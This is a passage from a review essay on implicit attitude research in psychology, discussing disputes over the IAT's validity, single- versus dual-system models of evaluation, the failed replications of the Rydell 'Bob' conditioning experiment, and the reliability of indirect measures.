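The most direct test of masking is to change how much pressure people feel. Payne, Burkley and Stokes did this in 2008 using the Affect Misattribution Procedure, an indirect measure in which a face appears for a tenth of a second, followed by a Chinese character. Participants rate how pleasant the character is and try to ignore the face. In the direct version, they see the same sequence but rate the face, on the same scale. The two versions correlated .71 when the experimenters encouraged frankness and .31 when they told participants to watch for racial bias in their answers. A 2015 replication in Italy found a smaller difference, .63 against .40.

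Ebersole, Andrighetto and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, repeated the experiment with 1,103 people at eight universities in the United States and Italy and found no reliable effect of pressure overall. In the American samples, agreement was higher under pressure (.58) than without it (.47). This does not fit the MODE model well, but the problem may lie more with the instructions than with the theory. The pressure hardly changed the average ratings that White Americans gave the faces, so it may not have led them to mask anything. Together with Nosek's finding that the wish to avoid appearing biased had only a weak effect across 57 topics, the replication suggests that masking explains a modest part of the disagreement.

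The replication better supports Payne and his co-authors' main hypothesis, that agreement is low partly because researchers compare tests with very different formats. Even the lower American figure of .47 is well above the .33 that Nosek found between a race IAT and a thermometer. Some of this gain may be artificial, since people who favour the ends of a scale could do so in both versions. But it is hard to see why matching the format would help so much if the tests measured largely unrelated attitudes.

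### Why one indirect test is not enough

In *The Implicit Association Test*, Schimmack (2021) argues that few studies could test whether the IAT measures a separate attitude. If an IAT and a questionnaire correlate at .2, they may measure different things, or the IAT may measure the same thing poorly. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need at least two indirect measures that work in different ways, so they can check whether the indirect measures agree better with each other than with self-reports.

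Most researchers had not checked this. According to Schimmack's preprint, over 100 of the 126 studies in the 2005 meta-analysis used only one indirect measure. He makes the same complaint about a 2007 study by Nosek and Smyth. They gave people IATs and self-reports on seven topics and found that separate implicit and explicit factors fitted the data better than a single factor per topic. But they used only one IAT for each topic, so anything peculiar to the flower–insect IAT, for instance, would count as part of an implicit attitude to flowers.

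This argument is correct, and it invalidates much of the older evidence. But it also means that a low correlation with a single indirect test cannot show that the test is a bad measure of the explicit attitude, just as it cannot show that a second attitude exists.

Bar-Anan and Vianello's 2018 study of politics, race and the self is important to the dispute because it has several indirect measures for each topic. But many of these were variants of the IAT, such as the shorter Brief IAT. When Schimmack fitted a two-attitude model to the race data, the IAT variants largely defined the implicit factor. Evaluative priming loaded only weakly on it, and the Affect Misattribution Procedure grouped with the self-reports. A model with one racial attitude and a method factor for the IAT variants fitted practically as well.

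Bar-Anan and Vianello had included their own method factor, but they assumed it was the same for all indirect measures and all topics. In *Open Communication about the invalidity of the race IAT*, Schimmack reports that the race IAT loaded only .11 on this factor and the Brief IAT only .02. The product of these loadings is .0022, so the factor accounted for almost none of the .52 correlation between the two tests. In Bar-Anan and Vianello's model, the rest counted as evidence of an implicit racial attitude.

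He then compared two models of the race data. In the first, the IAT variants shared no method variance, and the race IAT loaded .66 on the implicit factor, which implies that about 43% of its variance was valid. In the second, the variants could share method variance, and the loading dropped to .47, which implies 22% valid variance. The second model fitted significantly better, even allowing for its greater flexibility.

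Half of the test's apparent validity therefore depended on assuming that two very similar tests agree only because of the attitude they measure. Schimmack was right to reject that implausible assumption, but his method factor is harder to interpret. A general knack for IATs should raise or lower a person's scores on every topic, but the IAT method factors for race and the self correlated about .4, while those for politics and the self correlated about −.3. Whatever the race IATs share beyond the explicit attitude seems to be fairly specific to race. It may be a response to the particular faces in the tests, or an automatic racial attitude that only IATs detect well. Schimmack's best argument against an automatic attitude is that the factor was unrelated to how much contact people had with Black people.

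### Why agreement varies by topic

Schimmack also argues that the IAT agrees much better with self-reports on politics than on race because it measures political preferences better. He estimates that political orientation accounts for 64% of the variance in political IATs, while racial preferences account for only about 20% of the variance in race IATs. He attributes much of this difference to how evenly people divide. In the 2018 data, 69% of people associated Democrats with good, 78% associated White people with good, and 90% associated themselves with good. Whether a person's IAT score was above or below zero explained 38% of the variance in stated preferences for politics, but only 4% for race and 1% for the self. The size of the score explained another 7% for politics and 6% for race.

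On this account, the political IAT works well mainly because it can separate two camps, whereas most people fall into the same camp on self-esteem. Schimmack acknowledges that this explanation is incomplete, because the differences between topics remained in an analysis that should have removed the effect of uneven groups. The explanation is also compatible with people having two separate attitudes, since any two tests will correlate poorly if nearly everyone is on the same side.

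Self-esteem is the hardest topic for a single-attitude model. Schimmack could fit one to the 2018 data, but it implied that only 12% of the variance in the Rosenberg scale, the standard self-esteem questionnaire, was valid, which he found surprising. In another dataset, the questionnaires agreed with ratings by people who knew the participants, but the indirect measures did not, and they barely agreed with one another. The indirect measures in that study most likely did not measure self-esteem of any kind very well. Weak agreement can mean that one of the tests has failed, in which case it is not evidence about how many attitudes people have.

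### The replies

Vianello and Bar-Anan (2021), in *Can the Implicit Association Test Measure Automatic Judgment?*, welcomed the reanalysis but argued that different choices of measures and model, guided by theory, lead to different conclusions. They accepted that the validation of the IAT is incomplete but still considered it the best available measure of individuals' automatic judgements. They also objected that Schimmack had analysed one topic at a time, because researchers need to compare several topics to identify method variance.

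Schimmack replied that analysing the topics together makes no difference if loadings on the shared method factor are near zero, as they were for the race IATs. He added that his model is simpler than their revised model and fits better, and that the political IAT's negative loading on the IAT method factor in their model is hard to interpret.

Two models of the same data disagree about which factor predicts past voting. In Vianello and Bar-Anan's model, the implicit political factor predicts it strongly (.66) and the explicit factor hardly at all (.10). In Schimmack's model, the coefficient is .71 for the explicit factor and .11 for the implicit one. The two factors correlate at about .9, so a small change in the model can shift nearly all the predictive weight from one to the other. Vianello and Bar-Anan are therefore right that Schimmack's conclusions depend on his modelling choices, but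 this undermines their own 2018 conclusions just as much. Schimmack's model fits better, which is a reason to prefer it, but fit alone cannot show whether its extra factor reflects method or attitude.

The raw correlations that Schimmack published in his answer depend on fewer assumptions:

| Topic | Self-rating and IAT | Self-rating and evaluative priming | IAT and evaluative priming |
|---|---|---|---|
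| Politics | .63 | .39 | .38 |
| Race | .31 | .15 | .24 |
| Self-esteem | .13 | −.05 | .02 |

Schimmack sees no sign of a separate implicit attitude here, because the two indirect measures do not agree with each other better than they agree with self-ratings. This is plainly right for politics. For race, the fairest comparison is between the last two columns, since noise in the priming task should lower both. Priming correlated .24 with the IAT but only .15 with self-ratings. The difference is small, and it could arise because both indirect tests depend on speeded responses. But a partly separate racial attitude would also produce it, so "no evidence" is too strong.

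Kurdi, Ratliff and Cunningham (2021) argued in *Can the Implicit Association Test Serve as a Valid Measure of Automatic Cognition?* that Schimmack's findings fit several existing theories and that correlations between methods are only one kind of evidence for validity. A test can capture automatic responses even if those responses reflect the same attitude that a questionnaire measures. In Fazio's model, for example, people have one attitude, and the IAT measures it before they have had a chance to adjust it.

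In his draft *Reply to Vianello, Bar-Anan, Kurdi, Ratliff, and Cunningham*, Schimmack accused them of confusing high correlations between latent factors with high correlations between tests. Latent factors can correlate at .9 even when the tests are noisy, and such a correlation is evidence against a separate implicit attitude, not evidence that the IAT is accurate. He also asked why anyone should use an IAT if a cheaper questionnaire measures the same thing. Kurdi and his co-authors are more convincing about what "automatic" requires. But if the IAT can be valid without measuring a separate attitude, as their defence implies, its low correlation with self-reports is no longer a reason to believe that there is one.

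Laukenmann and Calanchini (2025), in a paper on measures of racial bias, still cite both sides of the dispute over method variance: the close agreement Bar-Anan and Vianello found among indirect measures, and Schimmack's objection to how they modelled it.

Better models of the same correlations probably won't settle the dispute, because the strongest evidence against a single attitude comes from experiments that moved indirect measures and self-reports in opposite directions. To explain those results, a defender of one attitude has to assume that people can answer a question using information that has not yet changed their automatic reactions.

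## The case for two systems

Two-system theorists think that answering a question and reacting automatically depend on different mental processes. If so, people could answer using information that has not yet changed their automatic reactions. The theory that people hold two attitudes is about what the mind stores, whereas two-system theorists claim that people learn or use evaluations in two different ways. They can accept that both ways draw on the same stored knowledge.

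Much of the evidence comes from evaluative conditioning, in which people come to like something more after seeing it with something pleasant, or less after seeing it with something unpleasant. Advertisers rely on this when they show a drink next to a popular singer. *Contingency Awareness in Evaluative Conditioning* (Heycke, 2018) cites a meta-analysis of 253 studies that found an average effect of about half a standard deviation. Most psychologists now accept that the effect is real, but they disagree about whether explaining it requires one kind of learning or two.

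### Associations and propositions

Bertram Gawronski and Galen Bodenhausen's associative-propositional evaluation model, proposed in 2006, holds that people form attitudes through two kinds of learning. *Evaluative Conditioning From the Perspective of the Associative-Propositional Evaluation Model* (Gawronski and Bodenhausen, 2018) explains the model using aspirin. People often encounter aspirin and headaches together. Through associative learning, they form a mental link between the two, which makes aspirin seem slightly unpleasant. Through propositional learning, they form the belief that aspirin relieves headaches, which makes it seem good. The belief depends on how the two things are related and on whether the person accepts what she has heard about them, but the link forms regardless of either.

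Gawronski and Bodenhausen think the mind stores links and beliefs together in one network with several layers. A lower layer can link "aspirin" directly to "headache", while a higher layer records that aspirin relieves headaches. They therefore call their theory a dual-process theory and reject the idea of two kinds of stored attitude.

Two more processes turn this knowledge into a reaction and an answer. Take a woman who hears that the man who has just moved in next door stole a bicycle. A week later she learns that the thief was somebody else. According to the model, this is what happens when she next sees him:

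1. The sight of him activates her concept of him, and the activation spreads to linked concepts such as "thief". The correction has not removed this link.
2. Because "thief" is a negative concept, she feels a moment of dislike. An indirect measure such as the IAT should detect it.
3. If she has to judge him, she turns the feeling into a proposition: "I dislike this man."
4. She checks this proposition against other beliefs that seem relevant, such as "he did nothing wrong" and "it is unfair to dislike people who have done nothing wrong". The three do not fit together.
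5. She restores consistency, most likely by rejecting the first proposition. If a researcher asks, she says that she has nothing against him.

Her self-report is now neutral and her IAT score is negative. But she could also restore consistency by giving up a different belief. If she decides that the police have the wrong man, she can keep her dislike and report it, and the two measures will agree. The model predicts agreement when people accept their first reaction as a basis for their answer and disagreement when they reject it. This would explain the closer agreement that Hofmann and colleagues found for spontaneous answers, if that disputed result holds.

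Up to this point the model has much in common with Fazio's MODE model, in which people adjust an automatic evaluation before they report it. The two models differ mainly in how they explain where the evaluation comes from. Gawronski and Bodenhausen would count a reaction as evidence for a separate associative kind of learning if it matches the thing paired with the target even though the person knows that the relation between the two implies the opposite, or rejects the information as false. An example would be an automatic dislike of aspirin in someone who knows that it relieves headaches.

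### Slow and fast learning

Other theorists propose separate stores. Smith and DeCoster (2000), in *Dual-Process Models in Social and Cognitive Psychology*, argued that people have two memory systems, one that slowly picks up general regularities and one that can quickly record a single new event. Robert Rydell and Allen McConnell applied a similar division to attitudes in *Understanding implicit and explicit attitude change* (2006). In their theory, self-reports reflect a fast system that uses reasoning, while indirect measures reflect a slow system that accumulates pairings. The theory was first called the systems of reasoning account and later the systems of evaluation model.

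In their five experiments, self-reported attitudes changed quickly and depended on what people were trying to do with the information they read, while scores on the indirect measure changed slowly and did not depend on those goals. In a separate study, Rydell and colleagues (2006) varied how much information people received that contradicted their first impression. A small amount changed what people said, but indirect scores moved gradually and roughly linearly as the contrary information accumulated.

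In this theory, news of the neighbour's innocence should change the woman's stated opinion at once, but her automatic dislike should fade only after many ordinary, friendly encounters. In Gawronski and Bodenhausen's model, the dislike could change faster, because her new belief enters the same network as the old link, so a convincing correction could alter what comes to mind when she sees him. Rydell and McConnell also accept that people can hold two attitudes at once.

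### What a dissociation can show

These results could reflect two systems behind the measures, one fast and one slow, but IAT scores would also seem to lag behind if the IAT were simply a less sensitive test of the same evaluation. Heycke points out that Rydell and McConnell raised this second explanation themselves.

An invented example shows how easily this can happen. Three groups of 40 people read good things about a man called Sam. The first group then stops, the second reads 20 bad things about him, and the third reads 100. Each person has a single evaluation of Sam, which determines both of her scores:

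rating on a 9-point scale = 5 + 0.4 × evaluation

IAT score = 0.02 × evaluation

| Bad things read | Average evaluation | Average rating | Average IAT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 7.0 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 1 | 5.4 | 0.02 |
| 100 | −7 | 2.2 | −0.14 |

People within each group also differ for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 1.5 on the rating and 0.40 on the IAT. With 40 people per group, a difference between two groups is statistically significant if it exceeds about 0.67 on the rating or 0.18 on the IAT. After 20 bad things, the rating has fallen by 1.6, which is easily significant, but the IAT score has fallen by only 0.08, which is not. After 100, both falls are significant. An experimenter would see a fast explicit attitude and a slow implicit one, although there is only one evaluation and it changes at one speed.

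The same thing happens in memory research, where psychologists have long disputed whether recognising a word and processing it faster the second time depend on separate systems. *Does Study Duration Have Opposite Effects on Recognition and Repetition Priming?* (Berry, Ward and Shanks, 2017) reports seven experiments in which people saw items for between 40 and 2,250 milliseconds. Longer viewing improved recognition in every experiment. It had either no detectable effect on the speed measure or a smaller one in the same direction, as one would expect if both tests drew on a single memory but differed in sensitivity.

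Two tests that draw on a single evaluation of Sam can also produce a double dissociation, which psychologists often trust more. In a double dissociation, one change affects only the first test and another affects only the second. Suppose two more groups read so much praise of Sam that their evaluations average 20 and 32. Almost everyone in both groups rates him 9, the top of the scale, while the average IAT score rises from 0.40 in the first group to 0.64 in the second. Together with the earlier result, this change in the IAT alone makes a double dissociation.

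Both scores rise and fall with that evaluation, however, so no change in it could lower the rating while raising the IAT score. An experiment that moved the two measures in opposite directions would rule out a single evaluation behind both. Berry and colleagues looked for such a reversal in memory, because an earlier study had reported one, but did not find it. Rydell and colleagues reported one for attitudes.

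### The experiment with Bob

Rydell, McConnell, Mackie and colleagues (2006), in *Of Two Minds*, taught 50 people about a man called Bob. On each trial, a pleasant or unpleasant word flashed on the screen for 25 milliseconds, which the researchers believed was too brief for anyone to read it. A photograph of Bob replaced the word, and then a sentence describing a good or bad act appeared below the photograph. Participants guessed whether the act was typical of Bob and learned whether they were right.

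In the first block of 100 trials, half of the participants learned that good acts were typical of Bob and bad acts were not, while every flashed word was unpleasant. They then rated Bob and took an IAT about him. In the second block, they learned that Bob was bad, while the flashed words were pleasant, and they took both measures again. The other half went through the blocks in the opposite order.

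The design separates the two kinds of learning. Each block paired Bob with 50 good acts and 50 bad ones, and only the feedback showed which acts were true of him. A process that merely registered what appeared together should therefore have learned little from the sentences. It could have learned more from the flashed words, which were all pleasant or all unpleasant within a block.

The ratings followed the sentences, while the IAT scores followed the flashed words. When the sentences described Bob as a good man and the flashed words were unpleasant, people said they liked him, but their IAT scores were unfavorable. Both measures reversed in the second block. At the end, participants did no better than chance at picking the flashed words out of a longer list, which suggested that they had learned from words they never consciously saw.

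A difference in sensitivity cannot explain this result. By 2018 other researchers had cited the paper more than 200 times, and a review of conditioning without awareness had singled it out as particularly convincing. But the result rested on a complicated pattern in a small sample, and only Rydell and his co-workers had repeated it.

### The replications

Heycke, Gehrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Of two minds or one?*, tried twice to repeat the experiment, registering their plans before collecting the data. Heycke gives the details in his dissertation. The first attempt used 51 people in Cologne and a German translation of the materials. Ratings of Bob followed the sentences, as before, but this time the IAT scores did too. The data were about 29 times as likely if the flashed words had no effect as if they had the effect that Rydell and his colleagues reported.

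In the first attempt, the participants in Cologne could sometimes see the flashed words, which complicates the result. When they tried to pick the 20 flashed words from a list of 40, they got 12.5 right on average, while guessing would give 10. The original participants may also have seen some of the words. Some of the wrong options on their list had appeared elsewhere in the experiment, so they may have chosen those because they looked familiar, which would have made them seem to recognise fewer flashed words than they did. The wrong options on the German list were all new words.

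The researchers ran the second attempt at the University of Missouri with the original English materials. They first tested how briefly a word had to appear before people could no longer recognise it, and settled on 17 milliseconds. The 57 participants then recognised 10.07 words on average, almost exactly chance. Their IAT scores again followed the sentences, and the evidence against the original effect was slightly stronger, at about 34 to 1.

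The sentences did move the ratings nearly five times as far as the IAT scores, measured in standard deviations. In Missouri, the ratings shifted by 2.64 standard deviations and the IAT scores by 0.56. In Cologne, the shifts were 2.29 and 0.50. A gap like this, as in the example of Sam, could make the IAT look slow to change in a study that gave people less information.

Heycke was cautious about what the two failures showed. The words appeared for 17 milliseconds, which may have been too brief for them to register even unconsciously. Feedback stayed on screen for five seconds after each guess, so people's attention may have wandered before the next word flashed. The sentences could also have outweighed the words' effect on IAT scores, since Rydell and McConnell had already shown that 100 trials of readable information can change those scores. Both attempts used the same computer program,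 so an unnoticed quirk in it could have spoiled both.

A much larger project, which included both Rydell and psychologists with rival theories, has since addressed several of these doubts. *Of Two Minds: A registered replication* reports two further attempts with 593 people in four countries and three languages. The words appeared for 13 to 27 milliseconds, a range that includes the original 25. The team found overwhelming evidence against the dissociation and called the original effect "replicably non-replicable". Because the original experimenter took part, it is hard to blame the failure on hostile or careless replicators.

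The failure weakens Rydell and McConnell's theory most, because they needed the opposite movements to show that slow change on the IAT was more than low sensitivity. It weakens Gawronski and Bodenhausen's model less. In that model, beliefs enter the same network as associations, which easily explains why the sentences affected the IAT. Gawronski and Bodenhausen lose a striking demonstration that associations form without awareness. They also claim that associations form regardless of truth, but the experiment with Bob did not directly test that claim.

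### One process behind both measures

The replications largely fit the psychologist Jan De Houwer's propositional account, which he extended to indirect measures in *A propositional model of implicit evaluation* (2014). On this account, people learn from pairings only by forming beliefs about how things are related, which takes some awareness of the pairing. Once formed, a belief can come to mind automatically and influence an IAT as well as a rating. People could not form beliefs about Bob from words they did not see, so both measures should have followed the sentences, as they did in the replications.

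De Houwer explains disagreement between the two measures by proposing that a person holds many beliefs about the same thing and that some come to mind faster than others. The woman with the new neighbour believes that someone called him a thief, and also that the police cleared him. Under the time pressure of an IAT she may retrieve only the first belief, while a question gives her time to retrieve both. She learned both in the same way, and neither has to be an association of the kind that Gawronski and Bodenhausen describe.

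If the implicit and explicit measures reliably moved in opposite directions, that would show that they do not depend on a single quantity. It would not prove that there are two systems, because one kind of learning can produce two beliefs with opposite implications. The experiments in which Kurdi and colleagues moved the two measures in opposite directions are therefore evidence against a single evaluation behind both, but weaker evidence for two kinds of learning, since a propositional theorist can say that different beliefs guided the two responses.

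Gregg and colleagues' finding that automatic preferences for imaginary groups resisted reversal leaves more room for explanations other than two systems. Low sensitivity alone is a poor explanation, because the indirect measure had detected the preferences when people first formed them. But a score of zero on an IAT does not always mean a neutral evaluation. Heycke found that people's average IAT scores for Bob never fell below zero, even after they had learned that he was a bad man and said so in their ratings. If a test is biased towards one side in this way, an evaluation that has moved just past neutral can still produce a score on the original side.

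De Houwer's account can accommodate too much. Whenever two measures disagree, he can suppose that different beliefs came to mind, and unless he says in advance which ones, no result could count against his account. Gawronski and Bodenhausen have a similar problem, since they can explain either agreement or disagreement by whether people accepted their first reaction. They also regard part of the dispute as verbal. A network that records that aspirin relieves headaches could be called associative, because it consists of links, or propositional, because it represents a relation.

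Researchers still dispute whether seeing two things together creates a bare link between them in addition to any belief about their relation. An automatic dislike of aspirin would not settle this, because someone who knows that aspirin relieves headaches also knows that the two often go together, and this second belief might be what comes to mind. To rule out that explanation, an experimenter has to pair things without people forming any belief about the pairing, which is why the words that nobody could read were so important. In the other experiments in his dissertation, Heycke also found signs that conditioning does not occur when people truly cannot see one of the paired items, and he suspects that some earlier studies found conditioning because people could partly see the items.

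## The case against a stored attitude

Most of the theories so far assume that a person's memory contains an evaluation of spiders, or of Coke, which a good enough test would detect. Some psychologists and philosophers reject this assumption and think the measures correlate weakly because there is no single stored evaluation for both to detect. Fazio and Olson partly share this view. They suggest that people may work out an answer only when they fill in a questionnaire, but they still believe that a stored evaluation produces the automatic reaction.

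### Attitudes as traits

In *What is an Attitude?*, the philosopher Edouard Machery argues that an attitude is a trait, like honesty or courage. To have a negative attitude towards a group is to be disposed to think, feel and act in ways that express dislike, across a wide range of situations. Many mental states contribute to this disposition. In Machery's account of racism, which Lee sets out in *A Dispositional Account of Aversive Racism*, they include moral beliefs, fear, weak self-control and associations such as one between Black men and danger. None of these is the attitude itself, just as pride may help make a soldier brave but is not his courage.

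Machery concludes that there are no implicit or explicit attitudes, because attitudes are traits and those words apply only to mental states. If a man sincerely thinks he is brave and then runs away, we say he was wrong about himself, not that he has implicit cowardice. Someone who reports no prejudice but often acts in prejudiced ways may be wrong about herself in the same way.

An invented example shows how this could produce weak correlations. Suppose an attitude is the sum of twelve unrelated components that vary equally from person to person. An IAT measures four of them and a questionnaire measures four, with one in common. Even without random error, the two scores would correlate at only .25, close to the average of .24 that Hofmann and colleagues found. Yet each score would correlate .58 with the whole attitude, and their sum would correlate .73. Schimmack would treat the components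 that only the questionnaire measures as method variance, whereas Machery could count them as part of the attitude. To decide who is right, researchers would need to know whether those components affect what people do outside the test.

Lee objects that Machery's theory explains little about ambivalent people, such as those who sincerely believe in racial equality but whose less favourable feelings about another group lead them to discriminate subtly. If someone favours a group in some situations and disfavours it in others, Machery thinks no trait can predict that person's overall behaviour, and he denies that the person has an ambivalent attitude. But these are the people whose disagreeing scores prompted the dispute. Lee proposes describing an attitude by its whole distribution as well as its average. For example, two people can have the same average mood over several weeks although one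 is always calm and the other swings between joy and misery. Her proposal allows for ambivalence, but testing it would take far more measurements of each person than one IAT and one questionnaire.

### Evaluations made on the spot

In *The Four Deadly Sins of Implicit Attitude Research*, Sherman and Klein (2021) argue that people construct an evaluation as they respond, drawing on memory and on whatever the task and setting bring to mind. They reject the idea of an "Attitude Thing" that is already in the mind for a test to find. As evidence, they point out that indirect measures agree only modestly with one another and that their results vary with the context.

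Several mental processes also contribute to every response. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a printed word such as "blue". A child who cannot read does well because the word does not distract her, but an adult may do equally well by suppressing the urge to read it. Similarly, two people can get the same result on an IAT even though one has weak associations and the other overcomes strong ones.

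Sherman and his colleagues use the Quad model to separate these processes. It estimates four probabilities from people's errors: that an association comes to mind (A), that the person detects the correct response (D), that she overcomes the association if it conflicts with that response (O), and that she guesses correctly if neither an association nor detection guides her (G). When the association favours the wrong key:

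probability of a correct response = D × (1 − A + A × O) + (1 − A) × (1 − D) × G

Suppose two people both detect the correct response 90% of the time and guess correctly half the time. One has a weak association (A = .1) and never overcomes it, while the other has a much stronger one (A = .4) but overcomes it 79% of the time. Both would respond correctly on about 86% of these trials.

Using this model, Sherman and his colleagues found that older people show more bias on IATs largely because they are less able to overcome their associations, not because they have different ones. In another study, people's ability to detect correct responses and overcome associations was about as consistent between a race IAT and a flower–insect IAT as between two race IATs. So part of an IAT score reflects general skills unrelated to the topic. But the strength of the associations did depend on the topic, so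 even on Sherman and Klein's account, people bring something to the test that is specific to the group or object they are judging.

### Scores that shift with time and place

Gawronski (2019) reviews the evidence on stability in *Six Lessons for a Cogent Science of Implicit Bias and Its Criticism*. Two studies tested people on race, politics and the self, then tested them again one or two months later. Scores on indirect measures correlated .54 between the two occasions, compared with .75 for self-reports. This is some evidence against the theory that indirect measures detect an old attitude that persists after people change their minds, because one would expect the older attitude to give the steadier score.

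Indirect scores also shift with the setting in which a face appears, which members of a group the person has recently seen, and the person's mood. In a large comparison of 17 ways to reduce bias, some worked immediately, but a follow-up of the nine best found that none had a lasting effect. Gawronski suggests that these methods may have changed only what came to mind at the time, or that they may have changed what people remembered, but only for the setting in which they learned it. The participants took the tests online, and some may have been in a different setting the second time.

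Gawronski's reanalysis of an earlier study shows how much the exact target of an evaluation can matter. Scores on the Affect Misattribution Procedure, which used Black and White faces, correlated .45 with how much people said they liked those faces, but −.09 with thermometer ratings of Black and White people in general. The two self-reports correlated only .07 with each other, so the disagreement cannot have been between an implicit attitude and an explicit one. People seem to have evaluated the individual faces and the general categories in largely unrelated ways. In another study, scores on an IAT, which uses both faces and category labels, correlated about equally with the two kinds of self-report (.37 and .38).

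These results support Sherman and Klein's theory, but it also has to explain why self-reports are so stable. They may be stable because a question about "Black people" brings much the same information to mind each time, whereas people may notice different things in a series of faces.

### What "implicit" means

Corneille and Hütter (2020), in *Implicit?*, trace much of the confusion to the word "implicit", which attitude researchers use to mean "indirectly measured", "automatic" or "based on associations in memory". Once researchers call an IAT score an "implicit attitude", they can easily mistake its weak correlation with a questionnaire for a fact about two parts of the mind, when it is only a fact about two tests.

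Corneille and Hütter find this slip even in careful work. One article defines implicit evaluations as indirectly measured ones, then uses theories of separate mental systems to explain why they change slowly. Greenwald and Lai begin their review by referring to attitudes people may be unaware of, but end it by advising against reading "implicit" as "unconscious". Researchers who use the word to describe a mental process need evidence for that process beyond the type of test they used, and the word explains nothing if it means only "indirectly measured". Corneille and Hütter recommend that attitude researchers stop using the word.

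They also question whether there is a clear line between direct and indirect measures. The Modern Racism Scale is a borderline case because it measures people's evaluations through their opinions on related issues. Psychologists often treat people's tendency to like things more after seeing them repeatedly as a classic example of implicit cognition, yet they usually demonstrate it with ordinary ratings.

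Sherman and Klein add that you can't tell what kind of process something is from its speed. People can reason quickly and automatically, and associations sometimes take effort to bring to mind. Memory researchers once made a similar mistake when they attributed differences between direct and indirect tests to a difference between intentional and automatic memory. The indirect tests turned out to depend mostly on how items looked, and the direct tests mostly on what they meant.

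These criticisms weaken many arguments for two attitudes or two systems, but they do not show that either theory is false. Kurdi and colleagues moved the two kinds of measure in opposite directions in experiments, and that result would need explaining even if nobody used the word "implicit". The criticism has had some effect. Gawronski (2022) argued against equating implicit bias with bias on an indirect measure, and acknowledged that he had equated them in his 2019 article.

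### Stable averages and shared variance

The philosopher Chandra Sripada (2022), in *Whether implicit attitudes exist is one question*, defends stored associations by comparing the IAT to the Stroop task. Almost everyone takes longer to name the colour a word is printed in when the word names a different colour. The average delay is stable across sessions, but individuals' delays are too inconsistent to rank people well. Nobody concludes from this that readers lack an automatic association between words and their meanings. White Americans' average delay on the race IAT is of similar size and also recurs from session to session. Sripada argues that they probably share an association of roughly similar strength, which leaves few real differences by which the IAT could rank them.

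A weak correlation between tests therefore does not rule out a stored association, but stable averages do not prove there is one, because a stable environment could also produce them. Six-year-olds have the same average IAT scores as adults, although individuals' scores vary a lot, and Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2017) attributed this to both groups living in the same culture. *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)* instead proposes that each person has a stable bias, which the tests measure with a lot of random error. Averaging over 100 people reduces the random error to a tenth of its size for one person, so the group's score could be steady even if individual scores were not.

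Sripada and Machery also disagree less than they seem to. Sripada defines an implicit attitude as an automatic association between a social concept and something good or bad. Machery accepts that such associations exist and help produce attitudes, but does not think they are attitudes themselves.

The correlations between different indirect measures are harder for Sherman and Klein to explain. Cunningham and colleagues found that the stable parts of three such measures were strongly related. General skills could explain some of this, but they probably can't explain Bar-Anan and Vianello's finding that what the measures share differs by topic. Some lasting difference between people must carry over from one test to another, but it could be a difference in what they know or remember about a group rather than a ready-made evaluation of it. Granados Samayoa and Fazio (2017) cite evidence that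 such differences can come from experience. First-year college students' indirect scores were related to how well their contacts with Black people had gone in high school, though not at earlier ages.

The modest raw correlations between indirect measures are also weaker evidence for Sherman and Klein's theory than they appear. Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva note in *How Should We Think About Implicit Measures and Their Empirical "Anomalies"?* that evaluative priming has unsatisfactory internal consistency. A test that noisy would correlate weakly with any other, whether or not people have stored attitudes.

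### Telling context from error

An individual's score can change considerably through random error alone. Cummins and Hussey (2025) estimated this error in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures* by repeatedly resampling each person's responses from a single sitting. For a race IAT score of 0.35, which the Project Implicit website used to call a "moderate" bias, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 0.68. With that much error, a person's scores on two occasions could differ by 0.4 even if the person had not changed.

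Researchers can estimate how much of the variation is random by comparing agreement within a sitting with agreement between sittings. *Level-specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state-trait theory* sets out the usual division:

score = stable trait + state on that occasion + random error

If the IAT's internal consistency is .80 and its correlation between sittings is .50, then about 50% of the variance is stable, 30% is specific to the occasion and 20% is random error. Machery (2021), in *Anomalies in implicit attitudes research*, gives poor reliability as one reason for pessimism about indirect measures. Gawronski and his co-authors reply that he treats the 30% as a failure of measurement, when it may reflect real changes in what comes to mind. But tiredness, practice and a change of strategy can also affect all of a person's responses in one sitting. *The Reliability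 of Child-Friendly Race-Attitude Implicit Association Tests* found that two tests agreed less well than their internal consistency would suggest, even when people took both in one session.

Keeping the context the same on both occasions would help separate these explanations. If scores vary because of random error around a stable attitude, a constant context should make little difference to the correlation between occasions. If scores depend only on the context, the correlation should fall, because people in the same context would differ only by chance. If each person responds to a given context in a consistent way of their own, the correlation should rise. Gschwendner, Hofmann and Schmitt tested this in 2008 by adding background images to an IAT as a context. Over two weeks, scores correlated .29 on the ordinary version and .72 on the version with images. This is the best evidence that context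 explains much of the instability, but it comes from one study. The images may also have made the test more precise, so a replication should check that internal consistency is the same with and without them.

A larger analysis points more towards random error. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2023), in *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes*, applied the Quad model to six datasets in which 2,036 people took a race IAT twice. They measured how well each of the model's estimates agreed between the two occasions. They also simulated new responses from each person's estimates and checked whether the model could recover those estimates, treating a correlation above .70 as acceptable.

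| Process | Agreement between occasions | Recovery from simulated responses |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the correct response | .52 | .87 |
| White–good association | .32 | .59 |
| Black–bad association | .10 | .59 |
| Overcoming an association | .16 | .26 |
| Guessing | .01 | .17 |

The associations were much less stable than the ability to detect correct responses. But the model also recovered them less accurately, so Elder and colleagues could not tell whether people's associations had changed or the test had measured them poorly. The time between tests ranged from minutes to two years but made little difference to how well the associations agreed. If changes in people's circumstances were the main cause of instability, tests taken minutes apart should have agreed better. This comparison is weak because the two-year dataset had only 32 people and most of the datasets did not record where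 people took the tests.

A stronger experiment would test the same people twice in each of two settings, such as home and work. If the scores are noisy measures of one stable attitude, two scores from the same setting should correlate as well as two from different settings. If people instead construct their evaluations partly from the setting, scores from the same setting should correlate better.

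## What the prediction of behaviour shows

An IAT may pick up something that a questionnaire misses, but comparing the two tests cannot show whether this is part of a person's attitude or only part of how she does IATs. Her behaviour outside the tests is better evidence, because an attitude, unlike a knack for switching between sorting rules, should affect whom she trusts with her money.

Psychologists therefore ask whether adding indirect measures to self-reports improves predictions of behaviour, a property called incremental predictive validity. For example, they have studied how far people choose to sit from a Black person. Suppose a group of people give identical answers to a questionnaire about race. If those whose IAT scores indicate more negative attitudes towards Black people tend to sit further away, the IAT improves on predictions made from the questionnaire alone.

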